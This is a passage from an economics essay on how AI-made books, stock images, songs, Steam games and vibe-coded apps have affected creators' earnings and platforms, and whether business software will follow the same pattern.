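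Prominence matters less when users already know what they want. Aguiar and Waldfogel cite work by Blake, Nosko and Tadelis showing that sponsored results on Google can bring an advertiser a lot of traffic but have little effect on what people buy. Similarly, the owner of a famous game probably gains little from appearing on a store's front page, while an unknown studio may depend on it.

### Income and personalised feeds

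None of these studies measures creators' total income. The $77,000 from Today's Top Hits goes to the rights holders, and a performer on the major labels' average royalty of 26% would get at most about $20,000 of it. Extra listeners may also buy concert tickets, which the studies don't count. The figures for single songs probably greatly overstate the gain for musicians as a group, because subscribers pay a flat fee and a stream that a playlist adds to one song mostly takes royalties from others.

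The playlist estimates are also old. Aguiar and Waldfogel's come from 2017, and the data in the 2024 study stop in early 2020. Spotify has since relied more on personalized mixes and feeds. The methods used to study shared playlists don't work for a personal feed, because it has no 50th place and no single day on which a song reaches millions of followers, and only Spotify knows which songs it recommended to whom.

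Researchers inside a company can get around this, as in Aridor and colleagues' experiment at Netflix. But that experiment compared a fresh algorithm with a slightly stale one, so it doesn't show what would happen if Netflix promoted particular shows on purpose. Discovery Mode could provide more direct evidence for music, because labels turn it on for some songs and not others. Spotify would have to release the data, though.

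## What AI-made books, images, songs and games have done to their markets

Earlier floods of content came after companies removed an obstacle between creators and buyers. Amazon let authors sell books that publishers had rejected, and Valve stopped choosing which games to allow on Steam. Few such obstacles remained when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so generative AI has mainly cut the time it takes to make a work. Many of the new works are therefore ones that creators would once have thought not worth making, rather than ones that gatekeepers would have rejected.

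The earlier floods of new work contained hits because gatekeepers were bad at predicting them. Creators are also bad at predicting hits, so AI could lead to popular books that nobody would otherwise have written, but it could also produce mostly filler. We now have good evidence on books and stock images, and rougher evidence on songs and games.

### Books on Amazon

Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2020–2022 to over 300,000 by late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of Reimers and Waldfogel's work on AI. Releases of travel and sports books grew more than fivefold. Official records hardly showed the surge at first, because many self-publishing authors don't register their copyright or get a standard book number. Reimers and Waldfogel note that American copyright registrations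 for written works were about the same in 2024 as in 2020.

The study uses the number of reader ratings as a sign of how much people use a book, because Amazon's sales data weren't available. Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so the study counts ratings twice, about a month apart, and uses the change to compare books of different ages. Its main sample has 333,000 of the roughly 10 million e-books released between 2020 and 2025.

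More than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text, according to Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (latest revision, 2026). People use these books less than others, and their growing share explains why the average new book now gets fewer ratings, a worse sales rank and fewer stars. The number of modestly used books still rose because so many more books were released.

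Reimers and Waldfogel have lowered their estimate of how much AI books benefit readers. In January 2026 they wrote that AI could in the long run raise the consumer surplus from books by a quarter to a half. By May they estimated a gain of about 5% from the books released so far, or about 10% at the peak release rate. In the latest revision they conclude that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly".

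The May figures show why the gain is small. If authors had released as many books as before, but of the new, lower average quality, consumer surplus would have fallen by 13%. Because the number of books rose from 3.6 million in 2020–22 to 6.7 million in 2023–25, surplus rose by 5% instead. The extra books therefore added about a fifth to surplus, but most of that only made up for the lower average quality. The low estimate is notable because Waldfogel has made the case for cheap production. The true gain could be even lower, because logit models ignore the effort of searching.

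Reimers and Waldfogel attribute most of the gap in use between AI books and other books to who writes them, rather than to AI itself. This suggests that many of the people publishing with AI would have had few readers anyway. Authors who were already active before ChatGPT have kept releasing about as many books without AI as before, and have added AI books to them.

### Whether human authors earn less

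AI books could sell poorly and still take sales from other authors. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues measured this using a sample of 14,419 self-published e-books in romance, fantasy, crime and other popular genres, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each book through Pangram, an AI-writing detector, and matched the books to daily Amazon sales data from a large publisher. None of the books disclosed whether AI had written any of the text.

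| Share of the text that AI wrote | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Share of the best-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

The figures cover each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. On average, a book in the bottom row sold about 53% as many copies as one with no AI text. A few did very well, and the most successful took in $643,000 before Amazon's commission, from about 80,000 sales in its first year. Other authors rely on volume. An author known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per book.

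AI-heavy books' share of sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. Their share of new entries to each genre's top 25 also rose, from near zero to 31%. These rankings include only the sampled books, so they are not the same as Amazon's bestseller lists.

The study's largest growth figures need the most caution because its sample has no books from before January 2023 and so starts almost empty. The total number of released books in the sample grew 38-fold between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, while quarterly revenue grew about ninefold. If authors had released the same number of books every month, the total would still have grown 13-fold, from three months' worth of books to 39. The 38-fold rise therefore means that monthly releases averaged about three times their early-2023 rate.

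Comparing books at the same age avoids this problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the average revenue of books released in 2023 and 2025 over the same period after launch, counting only books that sold at least one copy. The average fell in six of eight genre groups. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so the fall can't come only from adding low-earning AI books to the average.

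Dilution would produce this result, but other explanations are possible. Average revenue rose in 2024, when AI books were already multiplying, before it fell. Books without AI text earned more in 2025 than in 2023 in only one group, fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI arrived last and had spread least. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as a sign that AI, rather than a general slump, caused the losses elsewhere. But a fashion for fantasy novels could also explain that group's gain, and they describe their comparisons as associational.

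The membership of the human-written group also changed. Almost every author was in it in early 2023, but by 2025 many had left it by starting to use AI. If those who left were mostly weak sellers, as Reimers and Waldfogel's findings suggest, the average for the remaining authors should have risen. It fell instead, which would strengthen the case for dilution. If those who left were mostly commercial writers with large followings, the fall exaggerates the loss.

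Human-written books' lead over AI-heavy books in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with more titles in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's reading subscription, than in genres with fewer. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, which may help little-known books.

Amazon's book pages carry no AI label, and most people do little better than chance at spotting AI text, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026). Dibia studied 863 reviews of three stars or fewer for 78 Amazon bestsellers. About 4% of the reviewers suspected AI authorship, but the share was 35% for books about generative AI. Half of the critical reviews of one book accused its author of using AI, yet it averaged 4.1 stars.

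Dilution now also matters in court. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about training AI on copyrighted books, Judge Chhabria wrote that flooding a market with substitutes could decide whether such training counts as fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. The authors who sued had offered no evidence of dilution, but Chakrabarty and colleagues present their results as such evidence. They also found that rare phrases from existing books covered 45% of the text of the 50 highest-earning AI-heavy books, compared with 38% for the top 50 without AI text. The overlap doesn't show that AI copied any particular book. If courts accept the dilution argument, some of the money could move to the owners of existing books, because AI companies would need their permission.

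### Stock images

The best evidence comes from stock images, which businesses, bloggers and journalists license. In December 2022 one of the largest stock-image sites announced that it would accept AI-made images if sellers labelled them, starting six months later. It continued to ban AI from images that show real brands, such as a Starbucks cup. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, therefore used searches for brands as a control group. A general fall in demand would affect brand searches as much as other searches, so if the two diverge only after the policy change, AI is probably the cause.

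The study tracked 1,841 search terms, which returned 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists. The table shows how a typical non-brand search changed after AI images arrived, compared with brand searches.

| Per month | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| Artists adding images | +89% | −22% |
| Images sold | +48% | −32% |

These percentages are converted from the study's logarithmic estimates. Its introduction gives smaller increases, 78% for new images and 39% for sales, apparently because those figures are the logarithmic estimates written as percentages without conversion.

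Sales grew more slowly than the number of artists, so sales per artist fell by about 22%. Artists who worked without AI sold about 12% fewer images each, and more than a fifth of them stopped adding images. Some gave up before they faced any competition from AI, as the number of new images fell by 11% in the six months between the announcement and the change.

Image buyers gained more from AI than book readers did. New images became more varied, and the images that people bought scored higher on a measure that predicts sales from an image's appearance. Images made without AI became slightly less varied, probably because so many artists had left.

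Artists working without AI fared better in searches that mostly return pictures of people. Sellers need signed permission from anyone recognisable in a picture, and an AI-made face may resemble a real person. Goldberg and Lam think this rule gives photographers a way to stand out.

The site pays artists 33% of the price of each image and keeps the rest. Goldberg and Lam conclude that it gained overall because it attracted more buyers and artists. But higher sales may not have raised its revenue, because buyers pay a monthly fee for a set number of images. If existing subscribers merely used more of their allowance, the site would have paid artists more without earning more. The study also has no direct record of sales, only of whether an image had sold by certain dates. Some photographers may have moved to brand images, which would make the effect of AI look larger than it was, although Goldberg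 and Lam got similar results with other control groups.

### Songs that few people play

AI-made content has grown faster in music than in the other markets, but people rarely listen to it. AI-made tracks were roughly 10% of daily uploads to Deezer in January 2025, 34% that November and 44% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). In July 2026 Deezer announced that the share had passed half at its peak in June, with about 90,000 AI-made tracks uploaded a day. In October the share was still above half only on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Apple Music's executives say that over a third of the music uploaded to their service is fully AI-made.

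AI-generated tracks get only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). If these figures cover the same period, and 85% of AI streams are fraudulent, genuine plays of AI music make up about 0.15–0.45% of all streams and fraudulent ones about 0.9–2.6%. Most of the fraud on Deezer therefore doesn't involve AI music.

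The fraud works like Cal's in the royalty example, but on a much larger scale. Venable (2026), a law firm, describes a North Carolina musician who pleaded guilty this year to a scheme involving hundreds of thousands of AI-made songs. The Next Web puts the sum at $8 million, which would take about 2 billion plays at $3.97 per thousand streams. If those plays were spread over 200,000 songs, each would get about 10,000, enough to pass Spotify's 1,000-stream threshold without making any one song conspicuous.

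Deezer's figure for real listening is a poor measure of demand, because the service keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists. Other evidence about listeners' tastes is mixed. In a 2025 survey Deezer commissioned, 97% of people couldn't tell two AI songs from a real one. Guessing would have produced a better score, so the test probably used unusually convincing songs. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports Luminate research that found interest in AI music fell during 2025, with no lasting rise in listening.

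Some people listen to AI music without knowing it. Deezer (2026) found that 57% of about 53,000 people who joined from other services in October had at least one fully AI-made track in their playlists. In its survey that autumn, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track in a playlist of several hundred is a small share, but it suggests that listeners don't avoid AI music when a service doesn't remove it.

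### What the streaming services did

Deezer doesn't pay for streams it judges to be fake, and since July it has been removing AI tracks that fraudsters use or that nobody has played for six months. It also plans to add an option by the end of 2026 that lets users exclude AI music from their searches. Deezer says its detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks. If about 90,000 human-made tracks arrive each day, up to nine a day could be left out of recommendations by mistake.

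Spotify has removed 50 million probably AI-made tracks from its recommendations in 2026, according to Schlinger's *Spotify verbannt im laufenden Jahr 50 Millionen KI-Tracks aus Empfehlungen* (2026). It has also deleted more than 75 million spam tracks, equal to about 30% of the 253 million tracks that Luminate counted on streaming services in 2025. Not all of the deleted tracks were necessarily AI-made, and a Spotify director cited in TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) dated the deletions to 2025.

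Spotify now puts "AI Persona" badges on AI-generated artists and keeps their music out of recommended playlists, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026). Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, has banned AI music, and Tidal, a smaller streaming service, has stopped paying for it, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026).

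This is strong evidence that the services control what listeners discover. A few companies decided, without a court or regulator telling them to, that up to half of new uploads should reach almost nobody. It also shows that a service's interest in cheap music has limits. Spotify has filled background playlists with music that costs it less, and AI tracks could be cheaper still, but it hides most of them. It probably values its deals with the labels and its reputation among listeners more than the saving.

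Musicians have so far lost little money to AI music on Deezer, because the service takes fake streams out of the royalty pool. They could be losing more on services that are worse at catching fraud. A study by CISAC, the international federation of societies that collect royalties for creators, estimates that nearly 25% of creators' revenue could be at risk by 2028. CISAC has an interest in a high figure, and Deezer's data don't suggest losses close to that yet.

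### Games on Steam

Valve has required developers to disclose AI-generated content on a game's Steam page since January 2024. In the newsletter article *Three years of AI on Steam*, fragwyz checked the pages of all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. AI-disclosed games were about 7% of releases in February 2024 and about a third by mid-2026. Monthly releases of AI-disclosed games rose from almost none to about 530, while those of other games rose only from about 1,030 to 1,320. The article projects that AI-disclosed games will pass half of releases in 2027 or 2028, but Output Lag's count shows they already had in November 2026.

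The disclosure is a crude measure. It applies equally to a game with one AI-made painting and to a game that generates its world as people play. Of the AI-disclosed games with significant revenue, 22% added the disclosure after release, mostly around the time Valve rewrote the rule in January 2026. Other developers may not disclose at all. If successful studios are the least likely to disclose, the comparison makes AI games look less successful than they are.

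Games that disclose AI use are about 55% as likely as other games released in the same month to reach 100 reviews, which corresponds to roughly 3,000 sales. That ratio hasn't improved in two years, even though AI models have improved a great deal. This may be partly because games take a long time to make, so those using the latest models aren't out yet.

Even at that rate, the number of successes grows. If developers would not otherwise have made these games, 530 of them a month produce as many modest successes as about 290 ordinary games, which is 28% of the number Steam received each month before AI. The real gain is smaller, because some studios would have made the same game without AI and paid an artist or a voice actor instead.

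Only 138 of about 9,400 AI-disclosed games reached 1,000 reviews, or roughly 30,000 sales. The top two games in a quarter often earned between 45% and 79% of all revenue from AI-disclosed games. Developers of successful games were three times as likely as those of failed games to disclose AI voices (24% against 8%) and translation (18% against 6%), and less likely to mention AI art. AI may have helped these studios sell good games in more countries, rather than making the games good.

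Games that disclosed AI use rose from about 3–6% of copies sold in 2024 to 10–27% in late 2025 and 2026. They may have taken sales from other new games, but the census can't show whether they did. New games' revenue fell in early 2026, but that doesn't prove it either, because older games were gaining at the same time.

### Who lost, and whether the platform gained

| | AI's share of new works | How those works sold | Who lost | Did the platform gain? |
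|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre e-books | 20% (2023–26) | 12% of sales | Probably authors who don't use AI | Unknown |
| Stock images | 36% | Total sales up 48% | Artists who don't use AI | Probably |
| Songs on Deezer | About 50% on peak days | 1–3% of streams, mostly fake | Few musicians so far | No sign of it |
| Steam games | About a third by mid-2026 | 55% as likely as others to reach 100 reviews | No clear evidence | No sign of it |

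Losses are clearest where buyers care least about who made the work. A journalist who needs a picture of a petrol pump has no reason to prefer a particular photographer, whereas a music fan usually searches for a singer by name. Genre fiction falls in between, since many readers follow favourite authors but also get through new books quickly.

Labels alone don't seem to protect creators. The image site labelled every AI picture and buyers still chose them, and some games on Steam have sold well despite disclosing their use of AI. Deezer went further by keeping AI music out of recommendations, and human musicians there have lost little. But Deezer's listeners may not have wanted AI music anyway, and four markets are too few to separate the effect of a platform's policy from that of its users' tastes.

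The aggregators haven't clearly profited from the increase in AI-made work either. Amazon takes a commission on every AI book, but it gains only if those books raise total spending, which Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample can't show because it leaves out everything released before 2023. Valve has more games to review and earns less from new ones. The streaming services collect the same monthly fee however many tracks they store, and now have to pay to detect fakes. None of these studies found a platform taking a larger share of each sale because of AI. The image site's share stayed at 67%, so any gain came from selling more images.

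## Whether software will follow the same pattern

AI has improved faster at writing code than at most other creative work, so the cost of making software may fall further than the cost of making songs or books did. But businesses do most of the spending on software, and they buy it very differently from how people choose songs.

### What AI can now do in programming

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model succeeds at in half of attempts. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and reports that it doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match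 or beat the skilled people who attempted the same tasks.

AI is weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Software also calls for judgement, because someone has to decide what a program should do before anyone can write it.

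*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that popular forecasts also exaggerate how long a task AI can handle in real work. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap matters most for long projects, and less for a phone app, which is small enough for one person to build with AI in pieces, checking each one.

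### A second rush into the app stores

Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app, spent about seven weeks last winter building a news reader with AI tools. It got 1,300 downloads and made about $500 in profit. In May he released an app that turns photos into digital postage stamps. It took about a week to make, got 20,000 downloads and earned about $3,000, according to The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Describing a program in plain words and letting AI write it is known as vibe coding.

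Two research firms, Sensor Tower and Appfigures, estimate how many new apps appear in Apple's App Store. Appfigures published its numbers in *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* in early December 2025, so its count for that year is incomplete.

| New apps in the App Store | Sensor Tower | Appfigures |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (peak) | 890,000 | over 1 million |
| 2022 | 420,000 | 434,000 |
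| 2024 | about 460,000 | 448,000 |
| 2025 | about 600,000 | 557,000 |
| First half of 2026 | about 560,000 | |

The rise sped up during 2026. Tilley (2026), in *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, cites Sensor Tower's count of 235,800 new apps in the first quarter, up 84% on a year earlier, which leaves about 324,000 of the first-half total for the second quarter. At that pace the store will pass its 2016 record. Apple told developers in June that they were submitting over 1,000 apps an hour (Burkhardt, 2026, *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*). That rate would produce over 4 million submissions in six months, nearly eight times the number of new apps, so most submissions must be updates or repeated attempts.

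Counts for Google Play are less consistent. 42matters' *Google Play Statistics and Trends 2026* (2026) gives an average of 1,688 new apps a day, or about 616,000 a year. Appfigures found that releases across both stores rose by 60% in the first quarter of 2026 and by 104% in April, according to Tech Edition's *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave* (2026). Releases on Apple's store alone rose by 80% and 89% over the same periods, so releases on Google Play must have grown more slowly than on Apple's store in the first quarter and faster in April.

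Sensor Tower estimates that App Store downloads grew by only 3% in 2025, to 35.4 billion, and by 2% in the first half of 2026, to 17.6 billion. The number of downloads per new app halved, from about 62,000 in the first half of 2025 to about 31,000 a year later. Older apps get many of those downloads, so neither number is what a new app can expect. Only about 10% of the more than 1.4 million apps launched on both stores in 2025 gained meaningful traction, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *1.4 million apps launched in 2025, but only 10% broke through* (2026).

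Much of the growth in downloads may also have gone to AI companies themselves. Downloads of apps such as ChatGPT doubled to over 3.8 billion across both stores in 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek together had almost half of them, up from 21% in 2023. AI apps have become easier to make, but downloads have become concentrated in fewer of them.

### What the stores gained, and how they responded

Appfigures estimates that Apple kept $34.21 billion of the $114.02 billion that people spent inside apps in 2025. That is exactly 30%, but small developers pay 15%, so Apple probably kept somewhat less. As a rough check on the spending total, Apple's *App Store ecosystem reaches record $1.4 trillion* (2026) reports that developers paid no commission on more than 90% of the $1.4 trillion of sales it counts, so they paid commission on less than $140 billion.

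The new apps have added little to this income so far. Apple charges developers $99 a year, so 560,000 new apps would bring in at most about $55 million even if a different developer had made each one. Eric Seufert, an analyst of mobile advertising, told The New York Times that AI-built apps may carry adverts instead of selling subscriptions, which are harder to set up. Apple earns no commission on those adverts. Phillip Shoemaker, who led the App Store from 2009 to 2016, said the store has no shelf space to fill, so apps that people use once do it little harm. He was more worried about junk and bad actors getting something past the reviewers.

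Apple still accepts AI-built apps, but its review queue has grown. One developer complained in March of waiting about a month for a review, while Apple says it reviews 90% of submissions within 48 hours. OECD's *AI-Powered Vibe Coding Overwhelms Apple's App Store Review Process* (2026) describes delays of up to 30 days and says that Apple has removed apps that broke its rules. Apple now uses AI to speed up reviews, according to 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* (2026), and objects to how some AI-built apps work.

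Google tightened its rules before the rush began. It required people with new personal accounts to verify themselves and test their apps. In 2024 it rejected 2.36 million apps and banned over 158,000 developer accounts (Bevan, *Google Play slashes app count by nearly half in quality overhaul*, 2025). The store shrank from 3.4 million apps in early 2024 to about 1.8 million in April 2025 (Android Authority, *Millions of Android apps have disappeared from the Play Store this year*, 2025). Appfigures noticed that the decline started before the purge formally began, so Google's rules may not explain all of it. Still, a company that can remove so many of its suppliers' products can do without nearly all of those suppliers, as Thompson would expect.

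### The first rush, and the price of an app

The App Store opened in 2008 with 500 apps. Releases grew until 2016, then fell by about half within two years. Users' spending on the App Store and Google Play still rose from $43.6 billion in 2016 to $83.6 billion in 2019, so the number of new apps is a poor guide to what a store earns.

Most developers gave up charging for downloads. Only 6% of the apps on Google Play between 2016 and 2019 had a download price, and by 2026 the share was 3%. Developers turned to purchases inside free apps and to adverts, which brought in just over two-thirds of all app revenue in the late 2010s. Adverts favour apps with very large audiences. A developer who earns a fifth of a cent each time someone opens an app needs 50,000 openings a day to make $100.

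Competition had therefore pushed the price of most apps to zero long before AI arrived. If the cost of making an app now falls by 90%, most apps won't get cheaper for users. Users could see fewer adverts or better free versions, and they will certainly see more apps.

### Apps that never appeared

The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, took effect in May 2018 and made apps more expensive to launch, so economists can use it to study the opposite of cheap entry. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, including Waldfogel, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google Play every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022).

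Their model applies Waldfogel's reasoning about record labels to app developers. The law raised the cost of launching an app and limited what developers could earn from users' data. Developers know how much revenue their existing apps bring in, so the law should mainly drive out apps with few users. They can only guess how much an unbuilt app would earn, so some future hits should also go unbuilt.

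About 1.4 million apps left in the year around the law's introduction, roughly 1.1 million more than usual, but they accounted for only a small share of total use. New releases fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40%.

Those last figures imply that the missing apps would have been about 85% as likely as the average app to reach 100,000 installations. Developers could hardly tell in advance which apps would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that an app store with so few new releases would reduce consumer surplus by 32% in the long run. The loss would be only about 13% if apps were much closer substitutes than the researchers estimate.

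It is less certain that the law caused all this. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, blame Google, which began removing outdated apps on a large scale in 2018. On one day in March, almost two months before the law took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared from Google Play. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps, and downloads on Google Play rose by about 16% over the year. Janßen and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave as those that didn't, and that new releases also halved on Apple's store. But releases there had been falling since 2016, so the comparison with Apple is weak evidence that the law was the cause.

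If developers are this bad at predicting which apps will succeed, doubling the number of new apps should produce nearly twice as many that users want. A rough calculation suggests that this hasn't happened yet. If Apple's store holds about 2 million apps, as it did in 2018, the extra releases in the first half of 2026 increased the number of available apps by about 7% on average over those months. In the GDPR model, that would raise use by about 4%, but growth in downloads slipped from 3% to 2%. AI-built apps may be worse than the apps the law deterred, because someone who gives up on an app over legal costs has at least judged it worth months of work.

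### Free code and the companies that run it

Open-source software, which anyone may copy, change and run without paying, is an older test of what happens when the price of software falls to zero. In a 2024 Harvard working paper, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated that writing the most widely used open-source programs once would cost $4.15 billion. If the programs didn't exist and every firm had to write its own, the cost would be $8.8 trillion. Nearly all of that difference goes to users. The $8.8 trillion estimate assumes that the replacements are written at human wages, so it shrinks as AI makes rewriting cheaper.

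Some of the income went to cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet. Suppose a small company writes a free database and earns money by supporting it. Amazon can offer the same database with almost no setup, on machines its customers already use, and add the charge to their existing bill. The company that wrote the code gets nothing from that sale. Amazon fits Teece's account better than Thompson's here, because it owns the other things a customer needs to use the free code. It isn't an aggregator by Thompson's definition, since every extra customer needs more computing power.

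Several companies changed their licences in response. In 2018 MongoDB, a database company, began requiring anyone who sold its program as a service to publish the code for the whole service. Amazon released its own database that worked with programs written for MongoDB. When Elastic, which makes search software, restricted its licence in 2021, Amazon took the last free version and developed it separately. HashiCorp's licence change in 2023 and Redis's in 2024 led to similar breakaway versions. A new licence covers only new code, so the old version stays free for rivals to build on. Elastic and Redis have since brought back an open-source option.

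MongoDB's revenue still grew from $267 million in the year to January 2019 to $2 billion in the year to January 2025. About 70% of the 2025 revenue came from its own hosted service, which runs on the big cloud providers' machines. So MongoDB earned most of its money from the same complement as the cloud providers, hosting, and paid them for computing. The providers don't publish how much of their cloud revenue depends on open-source programs, so it's impossible to say exactly how the money divides between them and the programs' creators.

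AI threatens a different source of income for open-source creators. Tailwind makes a very popular free tool for styling web pages and earns money from ready-made designs that developers discover while reading its documentation. AI tools now write the styling code for them, so fewer developers see those designs. Visits to the documentation fell by more than 40% while use of the tool grew, and in early 2026 Tailwind laid off three-quarters of its team.

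### What businesses pay for besides code

A company that buys payroll software also wants assurance that its staff will be paid correctly, and someone to hold responsible if they aren't. The software has to work with the company's bank, tax authority and accounts. AI makes the code cheaper, but someone must still be liable for mistakes. These requirements make it harder to switch payroll suppliers than puzzle games, which weakens any would-be aggregator. They also help large vendors with a record of reliability, much as fame helps a singer.

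Prices are consistent with this so far. In July 2026, Microsoft raised the price of a common business version of its office software from $36 to $39 per user per month. An 8% rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that cheap code has made office software interchangeable. But Microsoft added features at the same time, and a company of its size can raise prices when smaller vendors can't.

Switching is also difficult. A sales team may have ten years of customer records in one system, and its staff know where everything is. ServiceNow, which sells software for handling requests inside large companies, reported in January 2026 that customers had renewed 98% by value of the contracts due in the previous quarter. Its subscription revenue grew by 21% in a year. Salesforce, the largest seller of software for managing customers, loses about 8% of its business a year to cancellations. Its revenue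 rose by 10% in the year to January 2026, partly because it had bought another company.

At ServiceNow's rate the average contract would last 50 years, and at Salesforce's about 12. Those figures reflect decisions that customers made before the strongest coding models appeared, and many contracts run for several years, so any change in customers' decisions would take time to show up. AI could also make leaving easier, because moving records between systems is a task whose result a computer can check. That would weaken the vendors without necessarily helping an aggregator.

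Vendors also sell much of their software through their own salespeople and websites. Cloud providers' marketplaces are the closest thing to an app store for business software. Amazon's cut of most software sales in its marketplace fell to 3% or less in 2024, a tenth of what Apple and Valve usually charge. The vendor's own staff have often already found the customer, who uses the marketplace mainly because purchases there count towards money it has promised to spend with Amazon. A marketplace can't charge much for helping customers discover software if it doesn't control how they find it. Amazon's low fee is the clearest evidence that business software has so far escaped the pattern.

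### When each use costs money

A song costs almost nothing to play again, but an AI feature uses computing power every time. Suppose an app charges $10 a month, the app store takes $3, and each use of the AI feature costs the developer 2 cents. A customer who uses it 200 times a month costs $4, which leaves the developer $3. A customer who uses it 400 times costs $8, so the developer loses $1 while the store still earns $3. Selling the same subscription on a website with a 3% card fee would leave the developer $5.70 from the first customer and $1.70 from the second.

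This cost weakens aggregators by giving developers a stronger reason to sell outside the store. It also means that a platform that runs AI for its users does not meet Thompson's test of serving each extra user at almost no cost. But it favours companies that can buy computing power most cheaply, which are usually very large.

Vendors have begun to charge accordingly. Salesforce launched its AI customer-service agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation, when most business software had a fixed price per employee. Phone apps seem to be moving the same way. Obelisk Club's *App Store 2026 in numbers* (2026) examined 178,637 apps that reached the App Store's charts in October and early November. Of those selling subscriptions or other in-app purchases, 19.9% mentioned AI, compared with 6.6% of plain free apps. If apps that charge for AI features become common, Seufert's worry about adverts applies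 to fewer of the new apps and Apple collects more commission. Subscriptions and prices were already the most common complaint in one- and two-star reviews.

### Software that customers write for themselves

Someone who can have a tool made to order may never visit an app store. Pérez built the news reader because he wanted it, and he could have kept it on his own phone.

For a business, the choice between subscribing to a tool and building a replacement depends mostly on upkeep. Suppose a tool costs $30 per employee per month, or $360 a year. Building a replacement with AI costs $6,000, which the firm spreads over three years, and maintaining it takes an employee ten hours a month at $80 an hour. The replacement then costs $11,600 a year, so it saves money only for a firm with at least 33 users. If better AI halves the upkeep, the firm needs at least 19.

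The option to build their own software gives customers bargaining power, even if few of them use it. A firm that pays $36,000 a year for 100 users can credibly ask for a discount once its own version would cost a third as much. Cheap code can therefore lower prices for buyers without any vendor losing a customer. It also weakens aggregators, which earn no commission on tools that users make for themselves.

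In the best-known attempt, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that it was dropping Salesforce and Workday, which sells personnel software. Its chief executive later explained that Klarna had gathered its data into its own system and bought some software from other vendors, rather than replacing Salesforce and Workday with an AI model. METR's finding about judgement helps explain why full replacement is hard. A model can write the personnel system, but someone at the company has to know which rules the system must follow and notice when it gets one wrong.

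### The two cases, and what would settle them by 2028

The argument that aggregators will capture the value in software follows from Thompson's account of publishing. Once advertising networks sold access to readers across thousands of sites, any one site became replaceable, and publishers could do little but cut costs. In his late-2023 essay for Stratechery, Thompson also expected AI to produce content customised for each person. He was writing about media, but simple phone apps are in much the same position as those websites. They are free and have many close substitutes, and the store that lists them can delete hundreds of thousands of them.

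In late 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described most business applications as databases with rules on top, and said he expected AI agents to take over the rules. If he is right, customers will care less about which vendor's program the agents use, and vendors will become as interchangeable as websites.

Analysts at Appfigures, by contrast, see a revival for small developers. They say that subscriptions now give small apps a steady income, and that videos on TikTok and Instagram have taken unknown apps to the top of the charts. If so, the App Store no longer controls how users discover those apps, and Apple's commission rests on processing payments and controlling the phone. But TikTok and Instagram are also aggregators, so developers who rely on their recommendations instead of the App Store's rankings haven't become independent.

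The vendors' defence is stronger, because it rests on renewals, prices and direct sales, none of which depend on a platform. Naam's figures support it indirectly. If the tasks AI can finish in real workplaces are much shorter than those it finishes in tests, replacing a large business system will take longer than investors fear. But that gap could close quickly, and a vendor whose only asset is a simple program has little protection even now. Unlike business software, consumer apps already resemble music and games, with rising supply, flat demand and a strong intermediary.

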